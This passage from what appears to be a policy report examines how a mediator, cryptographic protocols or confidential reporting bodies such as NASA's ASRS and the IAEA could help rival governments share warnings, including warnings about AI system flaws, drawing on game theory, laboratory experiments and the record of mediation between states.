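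Another solution is to choose a mediator that wants to do what the rule requires. Ivanov (2010), in *Communication via a strategic mediator*, shows that for any sender bias, there is a mediator with its own goals who serves the receiver as well as one following the best possible rule. Mechtenberg and Münster explain that this mediator's bias must be a particular size and opposite to the sender's.

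At b = 1/4, the right mediator wants a response 1/6 weaker than the receiver does. After a serious report, it wants 7/12 − 1/6 = 5/12. This is halfway between the two responses it can bring about, 1/4 and 7/12, so it is indifferent between them and willing to tone down one report in ten. After a mild report, it prefers the mild message. A body close to the AI industry might be biased this way, since the industry dislikes restrictions.

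This arrangement is fragile. Under the same rule, a mediator with a slightly smaller bias would pass on every serious report, and one with a slightly larger bias would pass on none. Even a mediator with exactly the right bias is indifferent between passing on a serious report and toning it down. A receiver that began to suspect it of toning down too many reports would respond more strongly to mild messages. The mediator would then prefer to send only mild messages, which would confirm the suspicion. Nobody could measure an organisation's preferences precisely enough to prevent this.

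Knowing the direction of the bias may still help. When a government plays down its own accidents, the right mediator wants a stronger response than the receiver does, rather than a weaker one as with exaggerated warnings. An alarmist safety body would therefore be a poor choice to relay exaggerated warnings about others, but could be a good choice to receive governments' reports of their own accidents.

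A mediator that may be even more alarmist than the sender is an exception, because it can still reduce the receiver's loss. In Mechtenberg and Münster's model, severity is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. If the sender wants a response 0.55 above the severity, direct talk reveals only whether the severity is 0, and the receiver's average loss is 0.5. Suppose the mediator has a four in five chance of sharing the receiver's goals and a one in five chance of wanting a response a full point higher than the receiver does, and only the mediator knows which. When the severity is 0, the sender no longer claims it is 1, because an alarmist mediator would inflate that claim to the highest level and cause a response of about 2.4. By my calculation from their formula, the receiver's average loss falls to about 0.27.

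Kosenko (2020), in *Mediated Persuasion*, reaches a related conclusion about mediators that can only blur the evidence they are given. The receiver may gain if the mediator wants to reveal more than the sender does, but not everything. Kosenko's main example is credit rating. Of 30 securities underwritten by Merrill Lynch that had the top rating in 2007, 27 had fallen to junk by 2008. Kosenko suggests that ratings convey little when agencies rely on what issuers submit, and recommends that agencies do their own analysis.

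### When the mediator has information of its own

*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) models a different problem of trust, which arises when a mediator does its own analysis. A country must decide how much to demand from a rival without knowing whether the rival would fight. The mediator has some independent evidence. A mediator that cares only about peace will always say that the rival would fight, because a frightened country demands less. The country knows this, so it ignores the advice.

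An example in Kydd's 2002 draft of the article lets us calculate how large the temptation is. Two countries are dividing a prize worth 1, and the first holds 0.6 of it. A war would cost the first country 0.3, and it would win with probability 0.4. Half the time, the rival's costs are low enough that it would rather fight than accept the existing division. The mediator's evidence is right 60% of the time.

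Suppose the evidence suggests that the rival is unwilling to fight. If the mediator reports this and the country believes it, the country demands a share of 0.5 and the chance of war is 20%. If the mediator instead says the rival is willing to fight, the country demands about 0.42 and the chance of war is about 3%. A mediator that also loses 0.3 from war will report its evidence honestly only if it values the country's share roughly 0.8 to 1.4 times as much as the country does. The country therefore won't believe a neutral mediator or one that favors it too strongly.

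A mediator can be believed without making war less likely. In this example, the overall chance of war is 12.5% with or without the honest mediator, which only helps the country decide when to press its demands. Kydd finds that such a mediator makes war less likely when the rival is probably weak, but can make it more likely when the rival is probably resolved, because the mediator sometimes encourages a country that would otherwise have given way.

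Kydd illustrates the argument with two crises. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, tried to convince Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands, but they did not believe him. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević to accept a settlement over Kosovo. Kydd attributes the different outcomes to Haig's sympathy for Britain and Russia's sympathy for Serbia. This explanation is plausible, but NATO had also been bombing Serbia for weeks, so the two cases are weak evidence about the effect of a mediator's bias.

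The finding seems to contradict *Mediation and Peace*, which argues for an impartial mediator. Hörner and colleagues reconcile the two by pointing out that their mediator has no private information, whereas some bias may help a mediator that has its own information to convey. A mediator that only collects claims has a different problem. Kydd notes that a country that would bluff to its rival would also bluff to a mediator who believed it.

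Commitment seems to matter at least as much as the source of the information. Kydd's mediator decides what to say after seeing the evidence, while the one in *Mediation and Peace* must follow a rule. If Kydd's mediator could bind itself to report its evidence truthfully, its sympathies would no longer matter. A mediator that only collected reports but was free to edit them would still be tempted to relay the serious ones. However, independent information makes commitment harder to check, because a sender knows what it reported, but nobody outside the mediator's office knows what the mediator's analysts found.

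### Replacing the mediator

If the governments trust no organisation to do the job, they can try to do it themselves. The joint lottery that helps in direct talk isn't enough, because both sides see the result. They need a draw that lets each side see only its own part, like a hand of cards. Bárány and Füredi (1983), in *Mental Poker with Three or More Players*, showed how three or more people can deal cards fairly over the telephone.

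Bárány (1992), in *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune*, proved more generally that four or more players, by talking among themselves, can make any draw that an impartial person could make for them, with each player learning only its own part. Two rivals would therefore need two other governments to help. Nobody has to trust any single participant, but the result describes an equilibrium, in which no player gains by cheating alone, so it offers no protection if one of the helpers secretly works with one of the rivals.

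Bárány's method applies to games in which the players have no private information to report. *Universal Mechanisms* (Forges, 1990) extends the approach to games in which they do, again with at least four players. It shows that a single scheme of plain conversation can reproduce the results of any communication system, including a mediator, if the players first receive suitable private random signals, which Bárány's method can supply.

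Later work examines how players behave after someone has cheated. Laclau, Vida and Azacis (2024), in *Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information*, show that conversation can replace the mediator in essentially every case when there are four players and no private facts, even if each player must respond sensibly at every step.

Without a mediator, two governments need encryption. *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, 2000) shows how two players can draw a pair of secret instructions from a list they both know. This method could produce the sealed codebooks mentioned earlier, in which the sender and the receiver each have an alarm word and do not know whether the two words match.

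For b = 1/4, the words should differ one time in ten. With ten possible words, the governments could write a list of 900 pairs in which each word appears 81 times with itself and once with each of the other nine.

1. The first government shuffles the list, encrypts both halves of every pair and sends the result to the second.
2. The second government picks a pair and re-encrypts its first half, so that the first government can't recognise it, and sends that half back.
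3. The first government decrypts it and learns its own word. It then reveals the second halves of all the pairs, still in shuffled order.
4. The second government reads the word in the position it picked.

At the first two steps, each government also gives the other a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the government followed the instructions but does not reveal its secrets. At the last step, the second government checks the revealed word against the encrypted list. The whole exchange can take as few as five messages.

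The method assumes that neither side has enough computing power to break the encryption. The risk falls mainly on the first government, because the second government's choice stays hidden even from an opponent with unlimited computing power. If the second government could break the encryption, it would learn whether the words matched, and the noise would no longer protect anyone. Governments with large codebreaking agencies may be reluctant to assume that the other side can't break it.

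A player might also stop halfway. In Dodis and colleagues' protocol, the other player then responds with whatever hurts the cheat most, but they concede this may be an empty threat because it can hurt the punisher too. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* offers a version that avoids such threats for some games. The problem seems less serious for codebooks drawn before the sender knows of any danger. No word is then better than another, so neither government gains by quitting after it sees its own word.

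### Checking that the noise is real

The cryptographic method lets the governments check the amount of noise exactly. Both know that one pair in ten on the original list is mismatched, and the first government's proof shows that the encrypted list is a shuffled copy of that list. Neither government can tell whether its own pair is mismatched.

If a mediator prints the codebooks instead, the governments can test a sample. For example, the mediator could prepare 1,000 sealed pairs, and the governments could choose 900 to open by joint lottery. If the rule is to mismatch 10% of pairs, about 90 of those opened should be mismatched. A mediator that had printed only matching pairs would be caught at once, and one that had mismatched 8% would probably arouse suspicion. The unopened pairs remain secret and ready for use. But the mediator still knows which of them match, so the check helps show whether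 it kept to the rule but doesn't remove the risk of leaks.

The mediator also doesn't have to make the random draw. Lehrer (1996) showed that for a broad class of games, a mediator only needs to apply a fixed formula to the players' private messages and publish the result. *One Shot Public Mediated Talk* (1997) extends this to players with private facts to report.

A simple version for b = 1/4 shows how a formula could help with checking the mediator. The sender submits a secret digit from 0 to 9 with its report, and the receiver submits one too. The mediator adds the digits and tones down a serious report only if the sum ends in 0. As long as at least one side picks its digit at random, a serious report has a one in ten chance of being toned down, and the receiver can't tell whether a mild message is the result.

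The mediator could still ignore the sum, but if both sides had deposited sealed copies of what they submitted, an auditor could later prove even a single breach. Concern for its reputation would then deter the mediator from breaking the rule far more effectively than counting strong messages would. However, the audit would also reveal which warnings the mediator had toned down, so the audit would have to wait until the weaknesses described in those warnings had been repaired.

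## What experiments and the record of mediation show

The rules described so far work only if the receiver realizes that when no warning arrives, one may have been sent and lost, and if the sender expects the receiver to realize this. To test whether people reason this way, economists paid students to play the games in a laboratory, where a computer can follow the mediator's rule exactly. The students were more honest with a mediator than with each other, but they gained much less from mediation than the theory predicts.

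### Losing half the alarms

Blume and colleagues used the game about shared dangers and private setbacks with the payoffs given earlier. They recruited 456 undergraduates at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and made half of them senders and half receivers. The students played 60 rounds with randomly chosen partners and earned about 15 US dollars each.

Senders in the laboratory had to send either an alarm, which meant a shared danger, or a quiet message, which meant a setback. In two of the five versions of the game, the receiver got exactly what the sender sent. In the other three, a computer replaced half the alarms with quiet messages, and everyone knew this. The messages were worded as descriptions of the situation in some versions and as requests for a response in others, but by the end the wording made no difference to how the students played.

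The next table gives the results for the last ten rounds, as the 2019 version of the study reports them.

| | Direct talk | With the mediator | Theory, with the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders with a setback who sent the quiet message | 12% | 75% | 100% |
| Receivers who joined in precautions after an alarm | 13% | 68% | 100% |
| Sender's average payoff | 80.9 | 85.8 | 107.5 |
| Receiver's average payoff | 85.6 | 90.4 | 100 |

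Direct talk worked much better at the start than at the end. In the first ten rounds, 39% of senders with a setback admitted it, and shared dangers led to joint precautions about as often as they did with the mediator (42% with direct talk, 37% with the mediator). Senders then learned to raise false alarms, and receivers learned to ignore them. By the end, only 13% of shared dangers led to joint precautions under direct talk, compared with 35% with the mediator. Two governments that judged a new hotline by its first few messages could therefore easily think it was working.

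Both sides earned more with the mediator than in direct talk, but less than the 95 points each would have averaged if receivers had ignored every message and carried on. The main reason is that receivers exploited the sender in about 16% of rounds, with or without the mediator, though in theory they should never do so. If they had carried on in those mediated rounds instead, senders would have averaged about 100 points and receivers about 95.

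Nearly all of this exploitation in the mediated games followed a quiet message. Receivers exploited 23% of quiet messages. No belief about the senders could justify this, because even if all senders were honest, too many quiet messages would be alarms that did not get through. Blume and colleagues suggest that about a fifth of the students were playing as if there were no mediator.

Confusion among a fifth of players can do a lot of damage because it changes the best choice for everyone else. In theory, a sender with a setback loses 25 points by raising a false alarm. Against the receivers in the laboratory, it would have lost only about 4, because sending the quiet message now carried a real risk of exploitation. A quarter of the senders with setbacks raised false alarms. A receiver should join in after an alarm only if fewer than two in nine setbacks (about 22%) produce false alarms, and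 the students' rate was slightly higher. After an alarm, a receiver would therefore have averaged about 98 points by carrying on and 96 by joining in.

The students still stayed honest for all 60 rounds, perhaps out of habit or because they did not notice a difference of two points. But the mediator's rule had a safety margin, because it dropped half the alarms instead of the 30% that is best in theory, which would have left no margin.

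### When the words do not fit the rule

In the published version of the study, from 2023, Blume and colleagues add that the mediator helped with several kinds of wording, but not when the wording clashed with the rule.

Their explanation starts with words taken at their ordinary meaning, so the sender tells the truth and the receiver believes it. Each then works out its best reply to the other. In direct talk, a sender with a setback first works out that it should raise a false alarm. With a well-labelled mediator, the truth is already the sender's best reply, so further reasoning does not change what either side does.

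A mediator could instead pass on every alarm unchanged and turn half the quiet messages into alarms. In theory this rule works just as well, provided both sides swap the meanings of the two messages and use the quiet one to report a shared danger. But people who start from the ordinary meanings are unlikely to make that swap. A trusting receiver would exploit after a quiet message and carry on after an alarm. A sender with a setback would then average 70 points by being honest and get 130 by raising a false alarm, so senders would stop being honest.

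Blume and colleagues tried several standard ways of choosing between equilibria, including picking the one that is best for both sides, and all of them gave the same wrong prediction for the mismatched wording. The names of the messages therefore need as much care as the probabilities. This is a greater concern for two governments, which would also have to agree on the names in two languages.

### More honesty but no more peace

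In a 2020 working paper, Casella and colleagues tested the dispute over a prize in which each side is secretly strong or weak. The 144 participants were mostly undergraduates at Columbia University and Barnard College. Pairs of players divided 100 points, but war reduced the total to 70. The chance of being strong was one half in half the sessions and one third in the others.

Each session included 20 rounds of direct talk and 20 with a computer mediator. The computer followed the best possible rule, which stayed on a screen everyone could see. In another set of rounds, the students took turns as mediator and proposed whatever they liked.

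| | Direct talk | Student mediator | Computer mediator | Theory, best mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of being strong: 1/2** | | | | |
| Weak players who admitted it | 31% | 38% | 57% | 100% |
| Disputes that ended in peace | 57% | 50% | 55% | 87.5% |
| **Chance of being strong: 1/3** | | | | |
| Weak players who admitted it | 30% | 49% | 64% | 100% |
| Disputes that ended in peace | 49% | 40% | 46% | 78% |

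The mediator had a large effect on honesty but no clear effect on peace. Pooling the two versions, Casella and colleagues estimated that the computer mediator lowered the peace rate by 2.5 percentage points compared with direct talk, with a standard error of 2 points. The true effect could be zero, but a gain of more than about two points is unlikely. Direct talk produced roughly the peace rate they expected in a laboratory without a shared lottery, while the rate under mediation was about 30 points below that of its best equilibrium.

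### Why a few lies do so much damage

When the chance of being strong is one half, a strong country under the mediator's rule expects the same number of points from accepting an even split as from fighting. If one weak country in ten claims to be strong, the chance that a strong country offered an even split faces a weak rival rises from 42.9% to 43.7%. Fighting then yields 50.3 points on average, compared with 50 for the split, so a country that cares only about its own points should fight.

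Once some strong countries refuse an even split, other strong countries have more reason to refuse. A country's acceptance matters only if its rival also accepts. Weak countries always accept, so when some strong ones refuse, a rival that accepts is more likely to be weak, and fighting a weak rival would bring 70. In equilibrium, all strong countries refuse. Casella and colleagues prove that any expected amount of lying, however small, has this effect whenever the best rule hides the rival's strength. Even if every report remained honest, the chance of peace would fall from 87.5% to about 56% once strong countries stopped accepting even splits.

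Among the students, honest strong players rejected a little over a third of the even splits they were offered, fewer than the theory predicts when some players lie. But weak players who claimed to be strong also caused more wars, because the mediator withdraws from half of the disputes in which both sides report being strong.

This cannot explain the result in the other version of the game, where the chance of being strong is one third. Under the best rule for that version, the mediator hides nothing, and a little lying should reduce peace only a little. The mediator still brought no more peace than direct talk. Many strong players claimed to be weak and then rejected the mediator's proposal. They lost nothing by doing this, because a strong player gets 70 from a weak one whether by agreement or by war. Casella and colleagues suggest that these players may have wanted to decide for themselves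 when to fight instead of leaving it to the computer.

Few mistakes in either version reduced a player's earnings by much. When strong, more than 90% of players came within 5% of the most they could have earned against the others in the session, and 64% did when weak. The players also did not choose at random. The best rule for peace allows so little margin that choices nearly right for each player can still produce many wars.

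Casella and colleagues therefore recommend looking for rules that leave some margin for error. For example, the mediator could propose an even split to one in eight unequal pairs instead of three in eight, and to a quarter of pairs of strong countries instead of half. A weak country would then expect about 41 points from honesty and 40 from bluffing. A strong country offered an even split would expect about 47 from fighting. It would want to accept the split if other strong countries did, even if nearly half of all weak countries were bluffing.

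This slack lowers the best possible peace rate from 87.5% to about 81%. In theory, direct talk with a shared lottery can reach 80%, so making the rule sturdier would remove almost all of the mediator's advantage. The trade-off could be easier for warnings, at least in the game about shared dangers, where the receiver loses only 2 points and the sender 5 when the loss rate rises from 30% to 50%.

Players were less honest and reached peace less often with student mediators than with the computer. The student mediators earned 60 points if both sides accepted their proposal, 40 if they walked away and 20 if either side refused. When both players claimed to be strong, the mediators tended to walk away less often than the best rule requires, which is every time in the version with fewer strong players. This fits the earlier worry that real mediators will find it hard to break off talks. But the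 players also didn't know what rule a student mediator would follow, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the mediators' reluctance.

### Employees, survey answers and trust

Two other experiments come closer to the situation of someone afraid to report a problem. In *Eliciting Private Information with Noise*, Blume, Lai and Lim (2019) tested the survey method in which chance obscures each answer. They paid students for telling the truth, but too little to make honesty worthwhile if the question was asked directly. With the added noise, the same payment should have been enough. The students became more truthful, but many still lied, which undermines any estimate that assumes respondents follow the instructions.

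In a 2019 experiment on whistleblowing inside organizations, Sylvain Chassang and Christian Zehnder compared direct questions, randomized answers and a neutral mediator. According to an encyclopedia entry by Blume and colleagues, the mediator improved the flow of information as predicted. Randomized answers, which should have been useless in that setting, also did better than expected. The result is encouraging for confidential reporting by employees, but a government sharing information with a rival faces a different problem because the two are competitors.

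The same entry describes 2022 work by Guillaume Fréchette, Alessandro Lizzeri and Jacopo Perego, who varied how firmly a sender was bound to a disclosure rule it had chosen. Senders who were more firmly bound conveyed more information, which supports the theory's emphasis on commitment. But some senders were "commitment blind" and behaved as if nothing bound them. Like the receivers who forgot about the mediator, they had trouble understanding a game that differed from the one they were used to.

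In a more recent experiment on trust in the mediator, Brunetti, Ferreira and Tarroux (*When Does Mediation Work?*, presented in 2026) had pairs bargain after a task in which it was unclear whether effort or luck explained who had done better. Some pairs received a mediator's recommendation, some learned what the mediator thought was fair, and others received a recommendation that combined the views of several mediators. None of these systematically led to more agreements, faster bargaining or fairer outcomes.

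People who trusted the mediator reached more agreements than those who bargained alone, and did so faster. The effect was strongest when several mediators' views were combined. These results are preliminary, and people who trust mediators may simply be easier to bargain with. The mediators also gave opinions instead of adding noise to messages. Still, even a body that follows a perfect rule could achieve little if the two governments distrust it.

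### The record of mediation between states

Mediation between states is common. Casella and colleagues cite the political scientist Kyle Beardsley's 2011 estimate that half of all wars between states since the First World War, and a third of all international crises, involved a mediator. Jonathan Wilkenfeld and colleagues put the share of crises at almost two thirds for the years 1990 to 1996. Governments are therefore quite willing to accept a mediator, but these figures are little evidence of whether mediation helps.

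Salamanca (2023) notes that there is still no general consensus about what makes mediation succeed, and that mediators' bias is one of the main points of dispute. In 2006 the political scientist Robert Rauchhaus found that mediation was highly effective when it aimed to supply information the two sides lacked. That supports the idea that uncertainty between rivals causes conflict and that a third party can reduce it. But unlike his mediators, who help by making the facts clearer, the mediators in this report's models help by keeping some facts unclear.

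In *The Mediation Dilemma*, Beardsley concludes that mediation often stops the fighting in the short run but can leave a settlement that is more likely to break down later, particularly when the mediator relied on threats or rewards that then faded. A body that only passes on reports would have no such leverage, so it would avoid this problem but lack one of the tools that help mediators get agreements.

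Comparing mediated and unmediated crises is difficult because mediators do not enter disputes at random. Suppose there are 50 easy crises and 50 hard ones. Without a mediator, 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones end in a lasting settlement. A mediator raises each figure by ten percentage points. If mediators enter 10 of the easy crises and 40 of the hard ones, 42% of the mediated crises end in a lasting settlement, compared with 68% of the others. The totals make mediation appear harmful even though it helps in both kinds of crisis.

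The bias can also make mediation look more effective than it is. Both sides usually have to accept a mediator, and governments that do may already be looking for a way out. Mediators who care about their reputation may avoid cases where they expect to fail. Researchers can adjust for some differences between crises, such as the number of deaths or how long the rivals have been fighting. They cannot easily adjust for what each government privately knew about its strength or willingness to fight, which is the information the models are about.

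Political scientists, including Wilkenfeld and his colleagues, have asked people to act out historical crises with mediators trained to follow different protocols. The researchers choose who gets a mediator, which removes the selection problem. But a mediator may calm people down, suggest compromises and keep the talks going all at once, so these exercises are a poor way to learn what blurring messages does by itself.

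### From students to governments

In some respects, the laboratory conditions favored mediation. The students knew each other's payoffs, and the mediator was a computer that could not leak a report or depart from its rule. In the game about shared dangers, they also learned after every round what the situation had been and what the sender had actually said. That feedback helps people learn, but two governments couldn't have it, because it would reveal which warnings the mediator had suppressed. Governments also wouldn't get 60 rounds, which would take thirty years on a channel that carried two serious warnings a year.

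In other respects, laboratory experiments may be too harsh a test of the mediator's rule. Students learn the rule from a few minutes of instructions and a short quiz, while a foreign ministry's analysts can study it for months. Governments would probably be less likely than students to forget that silence may mean a warning was lost. However, the analysts may not be in the room when a frightening message arrives, and the sender has to judge how the rival's leaders will react, not only its analysts.

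Students may also start out more trusting than governments. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) report in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* that people in communication experiments persistently reveal more than the theory predicts. In their own experiment, most truthful messages were the best reply to what the sender believed about the other player, so a liking for honesty cannot be the whole explanation. Governments that expect their rivals to lie and to disbelieve them would have less reason to be truthful. Direct talk between them could therefore fail sooner than it did among the students, which would leave a mediator more room to help, although the governments could also distrust the mediator.

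Laboratory messages are also very simple. Researchers are still studying how much the form of a message matters even in ordinary cheap-talk experiments. *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025), for example, compares numbers with ordinary language. A real warning about an AI system would include technical details that the rival could partly check. A mediator could not tone it down just by changing one word, because the details would have to match the milder message.

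None of these experiments or historical studies tests a warning from one government to another about a shared danger. The students who played that game saw only letters and points. The game about strong and weak countries involves dividing a prize, and mediators in international crises usually deal with disputes that both sides already know about. If the danger is a hidden flaw in an AI system, the rival may not know there is anything to discuss. The usual measures of success, such as whether the parties signed an agreement or stopped fighting, would also be poor measures of a warning, since a good one may lead only to precautions that nobody announces.

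A closer test would use officials instead of students and leave them unsure of each other's payoffs. They would receive one or two serious warnings and never learn which messages the mediator had changed.

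## How existing accident-reporting bodies handle confidential reports

Until someone runs a test like that, the best evidence about real intermediaries comes from organizations that already receive reports of things the reporter might prefer to hide. Pilots tell an American agency about their own mistakes, and governments tell international agencies about radiation leaks, stolen nuclear material and disease outbreaks. These organizations differ in what they remove, merge or delay before passing a report on, what the reporter gets in return, and how firmly they are held to their own rules. Many of these differences depend on whether the reporter is a person or a government.

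### Why pilots report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), there was no system for sharing such details with other airlines.

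The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting program in the spring of 1975. It promised not to discipline most people who reported an incident promptly, but few came forward. *Nuclear-Power-Safety Reporting System* (Finlayson and Ims, 1983) explains that pilots did not see the FAA as impartial. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) reports that pilots and others who had earlier helped the FAA with a study of near collisions believed it had manipulated their data or left it out.

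The FAA might punish a pilot who sent it an honest report. Its promise not to do so would do little to reassure pilots if they expected the FAA to break it once it had a name and a violation. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, with the FAA providing most of the money.

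### What NASA removes and what it passes on

Each report form for NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen every report within five working days, and NASA combines reports of the same event into one record. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify details. NASA then returns the strip to the reporter as a receipt and eventually destroys the original report. Reynard, who directed the NASA office that ran the system, explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that analysts also replace the names of people, companies and aircraft in the text.

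Because NASA keeps no copy of the identification strip, it soon can no longer identify the reporter. This protects the reporter better than a promise of discretion, but it does not cover the first few days, when analysts may still need to call. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

NASA hides who reported a hazard but describes the hazard in as much detail as it can. Eisenbraun gives the example of a pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night. Air traffic control cleared him to descend to 3,500 feet and then gave him a heading. He had to ask at least three times before he learned that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. NASA had already received a similar report, so it alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures. To fix the problem, the FAA needed to know the place and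 the altitudes but not who the pilots were.

Most reports to NASA do not lead to an alert. In February 2026, the agency received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. Its analysts decide which hazards are serious enough for an alert, and NASA sends out urgent ones promptly after removing names. The remaining reports are used mainly for research and a public database. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that the agency does not verify the reports, so readers cannot treat them as established facts.

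The main exceptions to confidentiality are crimes and accidents. NASA sends these reports to the authorities with names attached, so confidentiality covers only near misses and hazards. The system loses little information this way, because investigators usually hear about a plane crash anyway. A government that could conceal a serious accident would have a much stronger reason to stay silent if reporting it meant losing confidentiality.

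### Two kinds of protection from punishment

Reynard distinguished two protections. The first prevents the FAA from using a report, or anything it learns from one, to punish anyone. The second can spare the reporter a penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation from someone else. Reynard thought that a system might succeed without the second protection but not without the first.

The second protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must also not have found the person in violation of its rules during the previous five years, and the person must prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days. The returned strip serves as proof. If these conditions are met, the FAA can still record a violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their license.

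These protections restrict the receiver, the FAA, more than the mediator. The FAA has given up some of the responses that reporters fear most, though this binds it much less than an arbitrator would. Because confidentiality and this restraint work together, the aviation system's success is not evidence that confidential mediation works on its own.

The FAA's commitment to waive penalties also came into doubt in March 1979, when its head, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would end the waiver. A single report then protected everyone involved in an incident, and Bond argued that this had undermined enforcement. By his count, the waiver had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA had completed 324. One airline had even given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to a violation.

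Pilots, controllers and members of Congress objected, and Bond accepted a compromise. From July 1979 the waiver covered only the person who filed the report. Until then, FAA inspectors had been able to ask NASA whether anyone had reported a particular incident. Under the new rules, reporters kept the proof of filing and chose whether to show it. The FAA also made its promise not to use the reports a regulation.

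That regulation still binds the FAA, but the waiver of penalties is only agency policy, which would be easier to change. Congress could call the head of the FAA to a hearing, and an advisory committee of pilots, controllers and others could complain on the reporters' behalf. Two rival governments have no legislature above them that could call their officials to a hearing.

### Does confidentiality bring in more reports?

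Pilots apparently cared a great deal about who would read their reports. The best evidence is from 1976, when NASA took over from the FAA as the recipient. Eisenbraun, drawing on testimony to Congress, says the number of reports rose about tenfold. The FAA's program had already offered a waiver of penalties, so the waiver alone cannot explain the increase.

Besides bringing in NASA, the FAA agreed to keep airline names and aircraft models out of the database. Most aviation organizations, which had opposed the FAA's own program, then urged their members to use the new one. The witnesses who described the increase to Congress were also trying to save the waiver. A tenfold rise is large enough that confidentiality probably contributed, but nobody can say how much.

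An earlier FAA program for reporting near collisions, which ran from 1968 to 1971, is harder to interpret because accounts of it differ. Eisenbraun writes that the FAA withdrew immunity after about a year, reports fell dramatically and the program collapsed. Finlayson and Ims write that pilots responded with little enthusiasm because they lacked confidence in the promised immunity. In both accounts, weak protection discouraged reporting, but only Eisenbraun describes a clear fall in reports after the protection ended.

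Narrowing the waiver in 1979 did no lasting damage to reporting, which supports Reynard's view that keeping reports out of the regulator's hands matters more. NASA had received 16,000 reports by March of that year, just under three years after the system opened, and took almost four more years to collect the next 16,000. That suggests a modest slowdown, but the government also dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers in 1981, which may explain part of it, since that group had been filing over two fifths of the reports. The total then rose to more than 297,000 by the mid-1990s.

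The system has received over 2.3 million reports, but the total is weaker evidence of trust in NASA than it might seem. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing with the White House budget office, estimates that the aviation system receives up to 126,000 reports a year, of which airlines forward 107,100 (85%) from their own reporting programs. Most reports therefore go to an employer first. Much of the recent growth may come from agreements with airlines, which often include their own protection from penalties.

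Air traffic controllers also began reporting far more often under a newer voluntary program that the FAA runs with their union. Rosenkrans (2012), in *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)*, writes that officials at NASA's system found the newer reports more candid and detailed. So outside control may be unnecessary where staff have other reasons to trust the process, such as a union that helps run it.

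More reports do not necessarily give an accurate picture of how often things go wrong. *ASRS*, NASA's paper on the case for confidential reporting, acknowledges that voluntary reports are not a representative sample. The waiver may skew the sample further, because it gives people a particular reason to report incidents in which they might have broken a rule. But the system was built to reveal hazards such as a misleading chart or a dangerous approach, and a few reports are enough to do that.

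Finlayson and Ims recommended a similar system for American nuclear plants, with a neutral third party outside both the regulator and the industry. They thought the plants' compulsory reports were too brief to explain why operators made mistakes. Their proposal concerned plant staff, who need protection from employers and regulators, whereas governments that report to each other have different fears.

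### What governments must say about a nuclear accident

Five months after the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986). A country must report an accident if radioactive material has escaped, or is likely to, and could cross a border in quantities that matter for another country's safety. It must immediately tell the IAEA and any countries that may be affected what happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. It must then promptly send them details that would help limit the harm, such as the likely cause, the amount released and the weather forecast.

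The IAEA has almost no discretion over how it shares an accident report. It must immediately pass the first notice on to its members, the other parties to the convention and any other country that may be affected, and it must supply the later details to any member that asks. A government can mark those details as confidential, which limits how others may use them but does not allow the IAEA to withhold them. The reporting government can also contact its neighbors directly.

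The convention therefore obliges governments to report accidents but does not make it safer for them to be honest. The government that had the accident still judges whether a release is likely to cross a border, and it faces no penalty under the convention for staying silent. Physical evidence partly makes up for this, because a government has less to gain from denial if it expects its neighbors to detect the radiation. Swedish monitoring stations detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union announced the accident. A danger that leaves no trace abroad would not put the same pressure on governments to report.

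The duty to report covers every nuclear reactor, wherever it is, along with fuel plants, waste sites and several other activities. The list does not mention nuclear weapons. A separate article lets governments choose to report accidents outside the list, and in 1986 the five recognized nuclear-weapon states declared that they intended to report weapons accidents too. No legal duty therefore covers the kind of accident that would reveal most to a rival, and other countries have only a statement of intent to rely on.

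### Reports that stay among members

Nuclear plants also have many smaller failures from which other operators can learn. The IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD group of mostly wealthy countries, run a joint system for sharing reports of these failures. The OECD's *Guidelines for the NEA Incident Reporting System*, which cover the NEA's original system, set the aim of collecting and distributing detailed information about significant incidents as soon as practicable. Access to the reports is restricted so that a government can describe a failure to other specialists without making it public.

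The public gets periodic summaries of the reports. According to the IAEA/NEA overview for 2015 to 2017, countries submitted 246 reports in those years, or about one a year for every five or six reactors operating worldwide at the time. The overview groups the lessons under human performance, equipment, and management and oversight. Judging whether the reporting rate is good or poor would require knowing how many reportable events occurred.

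This arrangement protects a government from embarrassment at home, but the other members still see the full report. It works because they all run nuclear plants and have little to gain from another country's faulty valve. If one member wanted to exploit the faults it read about, restricting access to members would not protect the country that reported them.

The IAEA collects more sensitive reports in its Incident and Trafficking Database, which covers thefts, losses and other unauthorized activities involving radioactive material. The IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)* dates the system to 1995 and describes its purpose as helping governments exchange information and spot patterns. Participation is voluntary. Members receive information about individual incidents, while public summaries mostly give totals.

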